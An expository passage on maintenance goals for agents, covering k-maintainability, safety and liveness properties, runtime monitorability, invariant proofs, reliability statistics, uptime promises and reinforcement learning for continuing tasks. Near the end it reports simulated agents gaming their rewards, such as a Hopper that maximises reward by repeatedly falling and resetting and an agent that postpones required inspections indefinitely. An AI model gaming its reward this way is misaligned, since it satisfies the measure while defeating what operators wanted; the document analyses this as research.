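Engineers, however, usually describe practical systems with variables instead of listing their states, and twenty yes-or-no variables produce more than a million states. For systems described this way, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means the worst-case running time of any algorithm grows exponentially with the length of the description. This remains true even if k is 1, every action has only one possible outcome, and there is only one exogenous action. With no exogenous actions and a fixed k, the problem is co-NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the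 interference.

The resulting control functions are reactive, since they prescribe no action while the condition holds. In the buffer example, an agent following one would stop at step 6 of the second table, with the second buffer still full. The hand-written control function uses the quiet time to clear the second buffer, which leaves the agent better prepared for the next insertion. The definition of k-maintainability is looser still, since it would allow an agent to switch off a working server as long as the agent could always get it running again within k steps.

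The definition, like the rules for maintenance goals in agent programs, doesn't cover how failures are detected. If a server crashes at 3 a.m. and nobody checks it until 9, those six hours don't count towards k unless the designer includes checking in the model. Baral and colleagues acknowledge a related limit when they compare their work with self-stabilization, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1974. A self-stabilizing network of machines returns to a legitimate state from any starting state, but each machine may have access only to its own state and its neighbours', so it can't follow a control function that depends on the state of the whole network.

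### Bounded repairs and the quiet window

k-maintainability goes some way towards recasting maintenance as a series of bounded tasks. Every attempt at repair ends within k steps, either because the condition holds or because something has interrupted the agent, in which case a new attempt begins. Such an attempt has a success test and a limit, so it fits the description of a bounded task. But there is no limit on the number of attempts, which is why the formula still begins with □. And unless the environment leaves a long enough quiet window from time to time, the attempts may never succeed.

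Sometimes a designer can enforce a period without outside changes. Nakamura and colleagues describe a company database in which every employee must belong to a listed department and every department must have a manager who works there. If someone deletes a manager's record, an automatic rule restores consistency by deleting the records of the department and everyone in it, so consistency is evidently not all the company should want. A stream of further changes could keep the database inconsistent, so database systems block outside changes until the rules have finished.

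The same paper gives a rule for limiting the rate of interference. If a system is k-maintainable and each step takes at most t seconds, the designer should allow at most one exogenous action every k × t seconds. For the two buffers, with steps of ten seconds, that means at most one insertion a minute. The bound on repairs then depends on a rate limiter that has to work for as long as the system runs.

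Saribatur, Baral and Eiter, in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, extend the idea to agents that carry out a sequence of actions at a time while the environment acts simultaneously. In their example, an agent looks for a person in a supermarket while seeing only part of it. On a 5-by-9 grid, its search policy 9-maintains the goal, which means the agent finds and reaches the person if they stay still for at least nine steps. The agent chooses a new plan when it has finished the old one, when the environment has made the rest of the plan impossible, or when it sees a way to reach the goal. The last two require it to keep watching while it carries out a plan, even though the task is bounded.

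### An adversary who never pauses

Suppose someone sends a new message whenever the agent is about to empty the inbox. The agent never gets k undisturbed steps and the inbox is never empty, yet the agent still k-maintains an empty inbox. The definition isn't quite vacuous here, because it excludes an idle agent, which wouldn't empty the inbox even if it had k undisturbed steps. So k-maintainability is a reasonable test of whether the agent is at fault, but an operator who needs the inbox empty can't rely on it.

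Nakamura and colleagues also proposed a graded version. A system is (k, l)-supportable if the agent can reach E within k steps even when up to l of those steps are exogenous actions. With l = 0, this is k-maintainability. In the two-buffer example, each insertion takes one step and creates as many as two more steps of work, so k has to be 6 for no insertions, 9 for one and 12 for two. An adversary who makes one insertion in every three actions can keep the agent from ever reaching E. A system that never gets stuck is stabilizable if and only if, for some m, it reaches E within m steps however many of them are exogenous.

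Research on resilient controllers uses a similar scale, and *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) gives an algorithm for finding the most resilient strategy in a broad class of games. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (2020) calls a controller ω-resilient if it meets its specification despite any finite number of large disturbances, and (ω+1)-resilient if it does so despite infinitely many. If insertions count as disturbances, the agent that tries to keep the first buffer empty is only ω-resilient, because it succeeds only once insertions stop, which never happens in a service with no planned end. An agent with the weaker goal of returning to at most two objects can cope with infinitely many insertions.

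An agent that can't beat its adversary can reasonably settle for a weaker goal. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) studies a general version of this, in which an agent has several specifications and looks for a strategy that guarantees as many of them as possible.

Another response is to ask only that the agent do its best. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains this through dominance. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible environment and better against at least one. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. Such strategies always exist, as *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) notes, whereas a strategy that guarantees success may not. The best-effort standard distinguishes a diligent agent from an idle one without requiring a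 choice of k, but an agent can meet it and still fail every time.

Whether a quiet window is a safe assumption depends on where the interference comes from. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2007) discuss plans such as trying to pick up an object until it works. Such a plan loops forever only if the object slips every time, and they consider failure in this "unfair" case usually acceptable. That seems right for slippery objects, which don't slip more when the robot most needs to hold them, but an attacker can choose to interfere at those moments.

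The two buffers show how much the timing of insertions matters. If each action has a one-in-three chance of being an insertion, the chance that the next six all belong to the agent is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, so the agent will eventually get a long enough window. An attacker who makes the same number of insertions, but always one in every three actions, never leaves the agent such a window.

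## Whether indefinite maintenance can be certified

A server log can show that a server has gone down, but it can't rule out future outages because it only covers events up to the present. The goal "keep the server up" has no end date, so anyone who wants assurance that it will be met needs something besides the log, such as a proof or a statistical argument, or has to accept a promise about a fixed period.

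### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, sorted properties of programs by what a finite stretch of behaviour can reveal about them. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. If a program stops, they repeat its final state forever. They then define two kinds of property:

- Safety: some "bad thing" never happens. If an execution σ lacks the property, then for some i, no continuation of its first i states has the property.
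- Liveness: some "good thing" eventually happens. Every finite stretch of behaviour has at least one continuation with the property.

The formula □p, "always p", is a safety property, because once the server has gone down, nothing later can make "always up" true. ◇p, "eventually p", is a liveness property, because a server that has been down for a year may still come back tomorrow. □◇p, "always eventually p", is also a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider give the similar example of a process that makes progress infinitely often. The "good thing" this property requires is an endless collection of events, so it is never complete.

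In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define a bad prefix as a finite stretch of behaviour after which the property fails whatever happens next. The bad prefixes of □p are the finite traces in which p is false at some step. A good prefix is a finite stretch after which the property holds whatever happens next. A record can refute a property only if it contains a bad prefix, and can confirm it only if it contains a good one.

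| Property | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| ◇p: the server is up at some point | Yes, once the server is up | No, it may come up later |
| □p: the server is always up | No, it may go down later | Yes, once the server is down |
| □◇p: the server always comes back | No, it may go down for good | No, it may come back again and again |

An agent told to restore a server can therefore prove that it has succeeded, while an agent told to keep one up can only ever be proved to have failed. (The table assumes that anything could happen next. Someone who knows that the hardware has burnt out and that nobody will replace it can refute ◇p straight away.)

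A maintenance goal with a stopping condition can be confirmed once that condition occurs. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "p until q" is one of their examples. The safety part is that p doesn't fail before q occurs, and the liveness part is that q eventually occurs. If a server has to stay up until a sale ends, an outage during the sale refutes the goal, and the end of the sale without an outage confirms it. The outcome is undecided only while the sale is still running and no outage has occurred.

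Safety properties alone can be too easy to satisfy. Lamport points out in *Liveness* that an algorithm trivially prevents two processes from being in a critical section at the same time if it never lets any process enter. Similarly, an agent could keep a network secure by unplugging it. The operator presumably also wants the network to carry traffic, and has to ask for that separately.

### Adding a deadline

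If an operator requires only that "the server always comes back", no log can confirm or refute that the goal is met. With a deadline, a log can refute the goal but still can't confirm it. The goal "restored within k steps of every failure" is □ within_k(p), which is the formula for k-maintainability without its allowance for interference. Any log with k + 1 consecutive steps of the server being down is a bad prefix, meaning that nothing that happens later can satisfy the goal.

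In the six-hour sale described earlier, the server was down at steps 2 and 3 and up again at step 4. If k is 1, the log shows at step 3 that the goal has been violated. If k is 2, the log shows no violation, but it can't confirm that the goal is met, since a longer outage may come later. The full k-maintainability formula also has bad prefixes, provided the log shows which changes came from outside.

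Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, noted that a promise to respond eventually is a classic liveness property, while a promise to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. He attributes the difference to time, which advances whether or not the system acts. A monitor therefore needs its own clock, because one that only reacts to messages from the server will raise no alarm when a dead server misses the deadline.

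The deadline also has to be a specific number. Suppose a provider promises that outages have some fixed maximum length but doesn't state it. After an outage of ten hours, the limit could still be eleven. Some large enough limit is consistent with any finite record, so no finite record can refute this promise, just as none can refute □◇p.

### What a monitor can decide

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system as it runs and gives verdicts on its behaviour. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes monitors with three verdicts, "true", "false" and "?". A monitor gives "true" or "false" only when no continuation could change that verdict. For □p, the monitor gives "?" while the server is up and "false" from the first outage onwards. For □◇p, it gives "?" forever.

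Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that a monitor is useless for a closely related property, "every request is eventually acknowledged". After any finite observation, an endless run of requests could still follow and violate the property, or an endless run of acknowledgements could follow and satisfy it.

Researchers disagree about which properties count as "monitorable". Bollig calls a property monitorable if a verdict remains possible whatever the monitor has seen. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, use a stricter definition, under which a monitor must detect every violation or every success.

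For example, the promise "the server always comes back, and nobody ever deletes the log" is monitorable on the looser definition, because somebody could delete the log at any time and so break the promise. But if the server goes down for good and nobody touches the log, the monitor shows "?" forever. Amara and colleagues make this objection to a 2025 paper that applied the looser definition to properties with time limits. Their stricter definition seems closer to what an operator would expect "monitorable" to mean.

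They also give a test that needs only the formula. It applies to metric temporal logic, which extends linear temporal logic with time limits such as "within 5 minutes". To apply the test, one rewrites each "always" as "not eventually not" and counts the negations in front of each "eventually" that has no time limit. A monitor can detect every violation if every count is odd, and every success if every count is even. If every "eventually" has a time limit, it can detect both.

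"Every outage ends within 5 minutes" becomes "not eventually (an outage that does not end within 5 minutes)". Its only unlimited "eventually" has one negation in front of it, so a monitor can detect every violation. "Every outage eventually ends" becomes "not eventually (an outage that does not eventually end)". The first "eventually" has one negation in front of it, but the second has two, so the formula fails the test.

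Amjad and colleagues compared several definitions of monitorability and checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle. On the strictest definition, a property is monitorable if a finite observation always settles whether it holds. They proved that this is the case exactly when both the property and its negation are safety properties. "The server stays up for the next 30 days" meets this definition, but "the server stays up" doesn't, because no finite observation can confirm that it will stay up indefinitely.

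All of these results are more useful for uptime than for security, because a monitor can usually see whether a server is responding but not whether a network is secure. Bollig gives an example of a system that looks the same to its observer whether or not an error has occurred, so no monitor can detect the error. In another, a visible sign follows every error, but the delay can be arbitrarily long, so a monitor eventually finds every error but with no guaranteed time limit.

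### Proof by invariant

A proof can certify "always", because it covers every step without observing any of them. The standard method for safety properties is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Consider a program that writes logs to a 100 GB disk:

1. Start with the disk empty.
2. Write 10 GB of logs.
3. If less than 20 GB is free, delete all the logs. Go back to line 2.

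The goal is that the disk never fills up. The statement "some space is free whenever line 2 begins" is true, but it isn't enough to prove this. It allows a state with 5 GB free, which the program never reaches but from which the next write would fill the disk.

The stronger statement "at least 20 GB is free whenever line 2 begins" works. It is true on the first pass, when 100 GB is free. If it is true on one pass, line 2 leaves at least 10 GB free, so the disk doesn't fill on that pass. If less than 20 GB is then free, line 3 deletes the logs, which frees all 100 GB, so the statement is also true on the next pass. The disk therefore never fills, however long the program runs.

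Computers can do much of the work of certifying indefinite maintenance for systems with finitely many states. Kupferman and Vardi showed how to reduce checking any safety property to checking whether a system can reach a bad state. For properties in general, a program has to do the harder job of searching for cycles that the system could repeat forever.

Liveness needs a different kind of proof, which according to Alpern and Schneider depends on a well-foundedness argument. The argument typically uses a quantity that decreases with each step and can't decrease forever. If nothing interferes with a repair, the number of steps left in it is such a quantity. A proof can therefore establish □◇p for a model, even though no one could confirm it from a log.

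But the proof covers only the model. The three lines leave out other programs that write to the same disk, a delete command that fails because someone changed the permissions, and a busy day that produces 30 GB of logs in one pass. They also leave out every other reason for a server to go down. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, identified two problems with proofs: they can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the world. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce the first problem, and proof assistants have done so, but the second remains.

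Engineers in other fields allow for an imperfect model by building in a margin, such as by making a beam stronger than the calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is hard for software, which often has no clear equivalent of stress. The disk is an exception because free space is a quantity. A designer who worries about busy days can raise the limit from 20 GB to 50 GB, although no such margin helps if the delete command fails.

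An invariant proof has no time limit, but it stops applying if someone changes the program or one of its assumptions becomes false. The proof alone can't show whether either has happened. Somebody also has to maintain assumptions such as "nothing else writes to this disk." A monitor can help, because "at least 20 GB is free whenever line 2 begins" is a safety property, so a single reading below 20 GB at that point refutes it.

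### Failure-free time as evidence

A long record without failures is weaker evidence than a proof, but it comes from the real system. Suppose a server has run for 1,000 days without an outage. If every day carries the same risk r of an outage, independent of other days, the chance of n days in a row without an outage is (1 − r)ⁿ.

If the daily risk r is 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clear days is about 5%. A higher risk would make such a record even less likely. From 1,000 clear days, we can therefore put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the daily risk, with 95% confidence.

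A daily risk of 0.3% gives a two-in-three chance of at least one outage in the next year (1 − 0.997³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.67). This is the worst case consistent with the record, so the actual chance may be lower. The server would have to run for about 298 years without an outage to bring the limit on the yearly risk down to 1% with the same confidence. No number of days without an outage brings the limit down to zero. Under these assumptions, any daily risk above zero makes an outage certain in the long run, so a clean record can't certify □p.

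Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion by another method. They calculated that an observer with no previous opinion about a system, after seeing it run for a time t₀ without failure, should put the chance of a further time t without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). Such an observer would give a server with 1,000 clear days a 1,000/1,365, or 73%, chance of another clear year. The chance is 50% when t equals t₀, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the system run that long without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

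Some real requirements are this strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a civil aircraft limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

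Fixing bugs along the way doesn't make the method workable. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data on six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. It takes so long because the bugs that show up often are found early, and the rest show up very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

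Testing faster than real time can help with slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 16 days. For a flight control system with ten inputs a second, the figure stays above a million years. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but added that such testing leaves doubt about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that judges the results is correct. They also denied having set any universal numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

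The assumption of constant, independent risk may matter more than the arithmetic. A server whose software licence expires on day 1,001 runs without trouble for 1,000 days and then stops. Slow drift in the system or its surroundings also breaks the assumption, but is harder to notice. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

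Statistical evidence applies only to the same system under the same conditions, and maintenance involves changing the system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. A server that receives a security patch every month never runs for 1,000 days as the same system. Its operator can count the earlier days only by assuming that the patches introduced no serious faults.

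### Promises about a closed period

Service providers usually avoid the problem by promising a certain level of uptime over a fixed period. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of outage, according to Google's *Availability Table*. A finite record can show whether the provider kept this promise. The provider has broken it as soon as outages total more than 43.2 minutes. If there have been no outages by the time 43.2 minutes remain, the provider has already kept it, because even an outage lasting the rest of the period wouldn't exceed the allowance.

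A longer measurement period allows a longer single outage. Over a year, 99.9% uptime allows 8.76 hours of outage. A provider could use all of it in one night and still meet the target, although uptime for that month would be only 98.8%. An uptime target also doesn't distinguish one outage of 43.2 minutes from 2,592 outages of one second each. For air traffic control, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, so a requirement should account for how often failures happen as well as their total length.

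Uptime may not be the right quantity to measure. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company's services run in many places and are nearly always at least partly up, so Google measures the proportion of requests that succeed. With 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99%, up to 250 can fail each day and the target is still met. A complete outage at a quiet hour lowers this proportion only slightly, so the measure is reasonable for a shop but not for an emergency line.

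The period also has to end for a maintenance goal to be certified. "At least 99.9% in every 30-day period from now on" is a safety property, so a record can refute it but never confirm it. A record can neither refute nor confirm "an average of 99.9% in the long run", because later months can make up for any bad month and later outages can cancel any good one. Mazzocchi (2023) makes a similar distinction for response times, classing the minimum as a quantitative form of safety and the average as a quantitative form of liveness.

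A monthly uptime report covers only the past month, so it doesn't certify that the service will stay up during the next one. Customers tend to infer more from it. Google Cloud describes customers who, after six months of unbroken service, build their own systems on the assumption that the service will always be available. Google therefore takes some of its internal services down occasionally so that nobody depends on more availability than it has promised.

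## Episodes or an unending task in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Designers who train agents this way have to choose how much of the future counts. A customer judging a provider has the same problem. If the customer looks only at this month's uptime, the provider gains nothing this month from preventing an outage next month.

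### Three ways to add up rewards

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards from some point on, and training changes the policy to raise the expected return. If the task is to keep a server running, a designer might set the reward at 1 for each minute the server is up and 0 for each minute it is down.

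Episodic tasks end and start afresh, like games of noughts and crosses. Continuing tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, go on without a break. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, define one objective for episodic tasks and two for continuing ones. In each case the agent maximises an expected value:

- Episodic return: R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the step at which the episode ends.
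- Discounted return: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less.
- Average reward: (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_h)/h, in the limit as h grows without end.

Suppose a machine needs a service that costs 30 today and prevents a loss of 100 in five days.

| Objective | Value with the service | Value without it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode that ends in three days | −30 | 0 | Skip it |
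| Episode that ends in ten days | −30 | −100 | Service |
| Discounted, γ = 0.75 per day | −30 | −23.7 | Skip it |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 per day | −30 | −95.1 | Service |
| Average, if this happens once | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| Average, if this recurs every five days | −6 | −20 | Service |

An agent whose episode ends in three days skips the service because the loss would come after the episode ends. Discounting has a similar effect, but it reduces the weight of later losses gradually. With γ = 0.99, the service is worth doing if the loss is at most 119 days away, and with γ = 0.999 the limit is 1,203 days. Average reward has no such limit, but it gives no weight to anything that happens only once.

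*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that average reward is the proper objective for continuing tasks, since common discounted algorithms find different policies depending on the discount factor γ. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, add that an agent must approximate in large problems, and that often no policy available to it is then clearly better than all the others. A γ close enough to 1 leads to a policy with the best average reward, but the agent doesn't know the facts about the environment that determine how close is enough, and most discounted algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

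### Time limits that belong to the training

Designers often divide training into episodes of fixed length, even for tasks that have no end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains how to do this without teaching the agent that the task ends at the cut-off.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time is left. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every further step. An agent that observes the time left learns to jump at the last moment, while the best an agent can do without that information is never jump. When a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper could observe the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which the paper compares to a photo finish. This behavior would be unsuitable for a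 robot that has to keep going after the time limit.

If the limit exists only for training, the agent should count what would have come after it. Many algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the discounted return from each state s, and after each step they move the estimate for the previous state towards a target. When a step brings reward r and leads to state s′, the target should be:

- r, if the task itself has ended
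- r + γv(s′) otherwise, including when the training time has run out.

Suppose the agent skips the service and the episode stops after three days, before anything is lost. If the agent treats the cut-off as a real ending, skipping scores 0. If it instead adds the value of a neglected machine two days before its loss, which is −100γ², then skipping scores −100γ⁵ after discounting for the first three days. This is the same score as with no cut-off.

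The method works only if the agent correctly estimates the value of what happens after each episode stops. If every episode starts five days before the loss and stops after three days, the agent never sees a loss and can't learn that neglected machines are worth less, so some episodes have to start with a neglected machine. Hopper doesn't have this problem, because a robot in mid-hop is in much the same state at step 200 as at step 50. Pardo and his co-authors trained it in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

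### What average reward forgives

If an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at which p is true, a single step at which p is false makes □p false forever but has no effect on the long-run average. A server that is down for its first year and up ever after has an average of 1. So does a server that goes down only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, although it never stops having outages. This is reasonable for uptime, but for a goal such as "never breached" it means that a network from which attackers once stole every customer record scores as well as one they never entered.

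A designer can fix this with a reward machine, a small program that keeps track of what has happened and sets the reward accordingly. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes one that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on. The average reward is 1 if no violation ever happens and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that □p holds. After a breach, however, every policy gets 0, and the agent has no reason to remove the intruder. An operator who also wants the intruder removed has to reward that separately.

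Alur and his co-authors also proved that no discounted reward works for □p in every environment, even with memory. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 a day until the first breach, with γ = 0.99, and can choose between two firewalls. Firewall A has a 10% chance of a breach on the first day and is perfectly secure after that. Firewall B has a 0.01% chance of a breach every day. The discounted return is 90 for A and about 99 for B, so the agent chooses B. But A has a 90% chance of never being breached, while B is certain to be breached eventually. Many operators would still choose B, because it would last 27 years on average, so the discounted objective may be closer to what they want than "never breached" is.

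### Learning without resets

Besides ending an episode, a reset puts the agent back in a starting state. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested how well agents learn without this help. They adapted five tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which robots had to swim, stand up from lying down, reach for targets, push an object to a target, or run on four legs. They removed every reset and gave the four-legged robot a wider range of leg movement so that it could recover from flipping over.

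Four well-known algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) each ran ten times on every task, for three million steps per run. In swimming, standing up and running, none of the four learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs. All four did reasonably well at pushing.

Wan and her co-authors then added random resets, with a chance of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at each step. Measured from the level of a random policy, SAC's final reward rate rose by 1,384% in swimming, 201% in standing up and 150% in running, but hardly changed in pushing. These figures use whichever reset rate worked best, which favours resets slightly, but this bias is far too small to explain the largest gains.

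They found two reasons for the difference:

- Agents got stuck in poor states. In one run of the standing task, the robot's torso stayed near the same low position for a long time, although it was possible to get out. A reset would have moved it.
- Agents kept meeting unfamiliar states. In one swimming run, the angle of the robot's front tip drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, within a million steps. The robot's position is the same after each full turn, but the agent saw a new number every time.

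To check the second explanation, they converted the swimmer's angles to stay within one turn. Performance without resets then rose by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. Agents that run for years will presumably receive similar readings, such as a count of all requests served, and their designers can convert those too.

Farrahi and Mahmood found a similar problem with a simulated arm that normally returns to its starting position every 50 steps. Without those resets, it often froze or jammed against the limit of its joint. They mostly fixed this by making the agent act more randomly whenever its average reward stopped rising. This also worked on a real robot arm, although they tried it in only one run.

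Long horizons make learning harder in another way. If an agent earns r per step on average, then its discounted return from every state includes a common part of about r/(1 − γ). With r = 5 and γ = 0.999, that is 5,000. Only the differences between states help the agent choose actions, and small errors in estimating the 5,000 can hide them. *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from every reward. The error that the agent learns from then becomes:

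δ = R − R̄ + γV(S′) − V(S)

Here V is the agent's value estimate, and S and S′ are the states before and after the step.

Wan and her co-authors tried reward centering on 15 MuJoCo tasks, including the five without resets. The average improvement ranged from 9% for PPO to 158% for SAC. SAC's figure comes almost entirely from swimming, where it improved by 2,273%. Its average gain over the other 14 tasks was about 7%. Centering made a clearer difference when they added 100 to every reward. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, but it ruined almost all the results without centering and did no harm with it. Even with centering, a discount factor very close to 1 hurt performance in many cases, so distant consequences remain hard to learn.

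### Episodes that end in failure

Wan and her co-authors kept some resets in a second set of tasks, which produced the finding most relevant to the question of recasting maintenance. Five simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible. The simulator reset a robot when it flipped over or was about to fall, and the agent received a penalty of 10.

The experimenters trained each algorithm on two versions of each task. In the episodic version, the agent counted only its rewards up to the next reset. In the continuing version, it also counted rewards after the reset. They then ran all the policies on the continuing version for 10,000 steps. Policies from continuing training had the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 combinations of task and algorithm, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The trend was similar in six Atari games.

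The continuing policies mostly did better by failing more often. With SAC on the humanoid robot, the two kinds of training gave these results:

| | Continuing training | Episodic training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 8.01 | 6.16 |
| Resets in 10,000 steps | 163.5 | 1.4 |

An agent that counts no reward after a reset loses all future reward when it falls, so it learns to put avoiding falls above almost everything else. An agent trained on the continuing version learns that a reset will put it back on its feet at once. The penalties for 163.5 resets came to only about 0.16 per step, and moving more aggressively gained far more reward than that.

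This is evidence that training on bounded pieces can produce a worse policy for an unending task. The cause is that each piece ends at a failure, so the agent learns the wrong estimate of how bad a failure is. The length of the pieces isn't the cause, since an episode here could last until the robot fell. A server agent trained in episodes that end at the first crash might turn away traffic to avoid any risk of crashing. An agent trained on the continuing task might instead let the server crash every hour, because restarts are quick. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a crash does.

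The penalty therefore matters a great deal. When Wan and her co-authors raised it from 1 to 100, the humanoid trained with SAC went from 215 resets to 2. Its average reward before penalties hardly changed (7.64 and 7.61), so most of the 215 falls had not increased its reward. Farrahi and Mahmood had a more extreme case with Hopper, where the way to maximise average reward under the original reward function was to dive forward, fall, wait for the reset and dive again. They removed a small constant reward for staying upright and added a penalty of 500 for each fall, after which continuing training did as well as episodic training.

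Letting the agent decide when to reset gave mixed results. On the humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse than with automatic resets, and DDPG ended up worse than a random policy with automatic resets. The agents had to learn to walk and also to recognise when their position was hopeless.

### Which goals an agent can learn with a guarantee

A designer can also state the goal as a temporal-logic formula and have the agent maximise the probability of satisfying it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked when such an agent can be guaranteed to learn a near-optimal policy. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. An algorithm meets it if, after a number of trials that can be calculated in advance, its policy is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold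 for every ε and δ above zero and every environment of a given size.

They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard for a formula if and only if the first N steps, for some fixed N, always determine whether the formula is true. "The server is up for the next 100 steps" qualifies, but □p and ◇p do not. These are also the goals for which a monitor can always reach a verdict from a finite observation.

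Their proof uses pairs of environments that look alike until a rare event happens. Suppose an agent has to choose between a good firewall setting and a bad one, but doesn't know which is which. Each day, the bad setting has a small chance p of letting an intruder in permanently, and the good setting has the same chance p of shutting intruders out permanently. On all other days nothing happens.

If the agent tries the settings for N days in total, the chance that it sees nothing is (1 − p)^N, in which case it can only guess. To keep its chance of choosing the wrong setting below δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) days. For δ = 10%, that is 161 days if p is 1% and 16,094 days if p is 0.01%. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of days is sure to be enough.

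A time limit solves this because it makes very rare events unimportant. If the goal is only to avoid a breach for 100 days and p is 0.01%, the bad setting fails about 1% of the time, so a wrong guess does little harm. If p is large enough to matter within 100 days, the agent can discover it in a reasonable number of trials. But if the goal is never to be breached, the bad setting always fails in the end, however small p is.

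Despite the theorem, agents may still learn such goals in practice. When Yang and his co-authors ran several existing algorithms on an environment of this kind, the algorithms learned the right action, though they needed more trials when p was smaller. The guarantee is also possible if the designer knows a lower limit for the probabilities in the environment, but for rare failures and new kinds of attack, often nobody knows one.

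### Turning formulas into average rewards

An algorithm can still aim to find the best policy in the limit. Several groups have tried to do this by translating formulas into average rewards, so that existing algorithms can learn the policy.

A reward can favor a different choice than the formula □◇p, "always eventually p". Suppose p is true whenever a server is up. One server has a 99% chance of running forever and a 1% chance of never starting, while another is certain to be up exactly one day in every 30. If the agent earns 1 for each day its server is up, the first server averages 0.99 a day and the second about 0.03, but only the second is certain to satisfy □◇p. Alur and his co-authors proved that no single reward machine whose only input is whether p is true can avoid such mismatches in every environment. An operator would prefer the first server, so the mismatch counts against the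 formula at least as much as against the reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) avoids the obstacle with a reward machine that also records which transitions between states the agent has seen. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent keeps to a cycle of behaviour that appears, from the transitions recorded so far, to satisfy the formula. The agent then receives full reward every day even if the server is up only one day in 30. The translation is faithful to the formula, but the reward no longer measures uptime. The agent learns from this reward by solving a series of discounted problems with γ closer and closer to 1.

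Kazemi and his co-authors consider only formulas that stay true when any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the start, such as □◇p. These suit average reward because a finite stretch of bad behaviour at the start affects neither the formula's truth nor the average. Their agent learns in a single run without resets. The method assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent damage such as a rover's flat battery. It also can't handle □p, which becomes false if p is false at any point in the added stretch.

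They also let the agent earn other rewards, provided it satisfies the formula first. Because □◇p sets no deadline for p, the agent can keep delaying it to earn more. Suppose it must always eventually inspect a network, and each inspection takes two steps away from other work that earns 1 per step. If it works for k steps between inspections, it averages k/(k + 2) per step, which is 0.83 for k = 10 and 0.998 for k = 1,000. The best policy is to make each gap longer than the last. The agent then averages 1 and satisfies the formula, even though its inspections become arbitrarily rare. During training, their reward machine requires the event at random moments and penalises the agent until it happens. Keeping that rule in the final policy would stop the gaps from growing without limit, but would slightly reduce the agent's reward.

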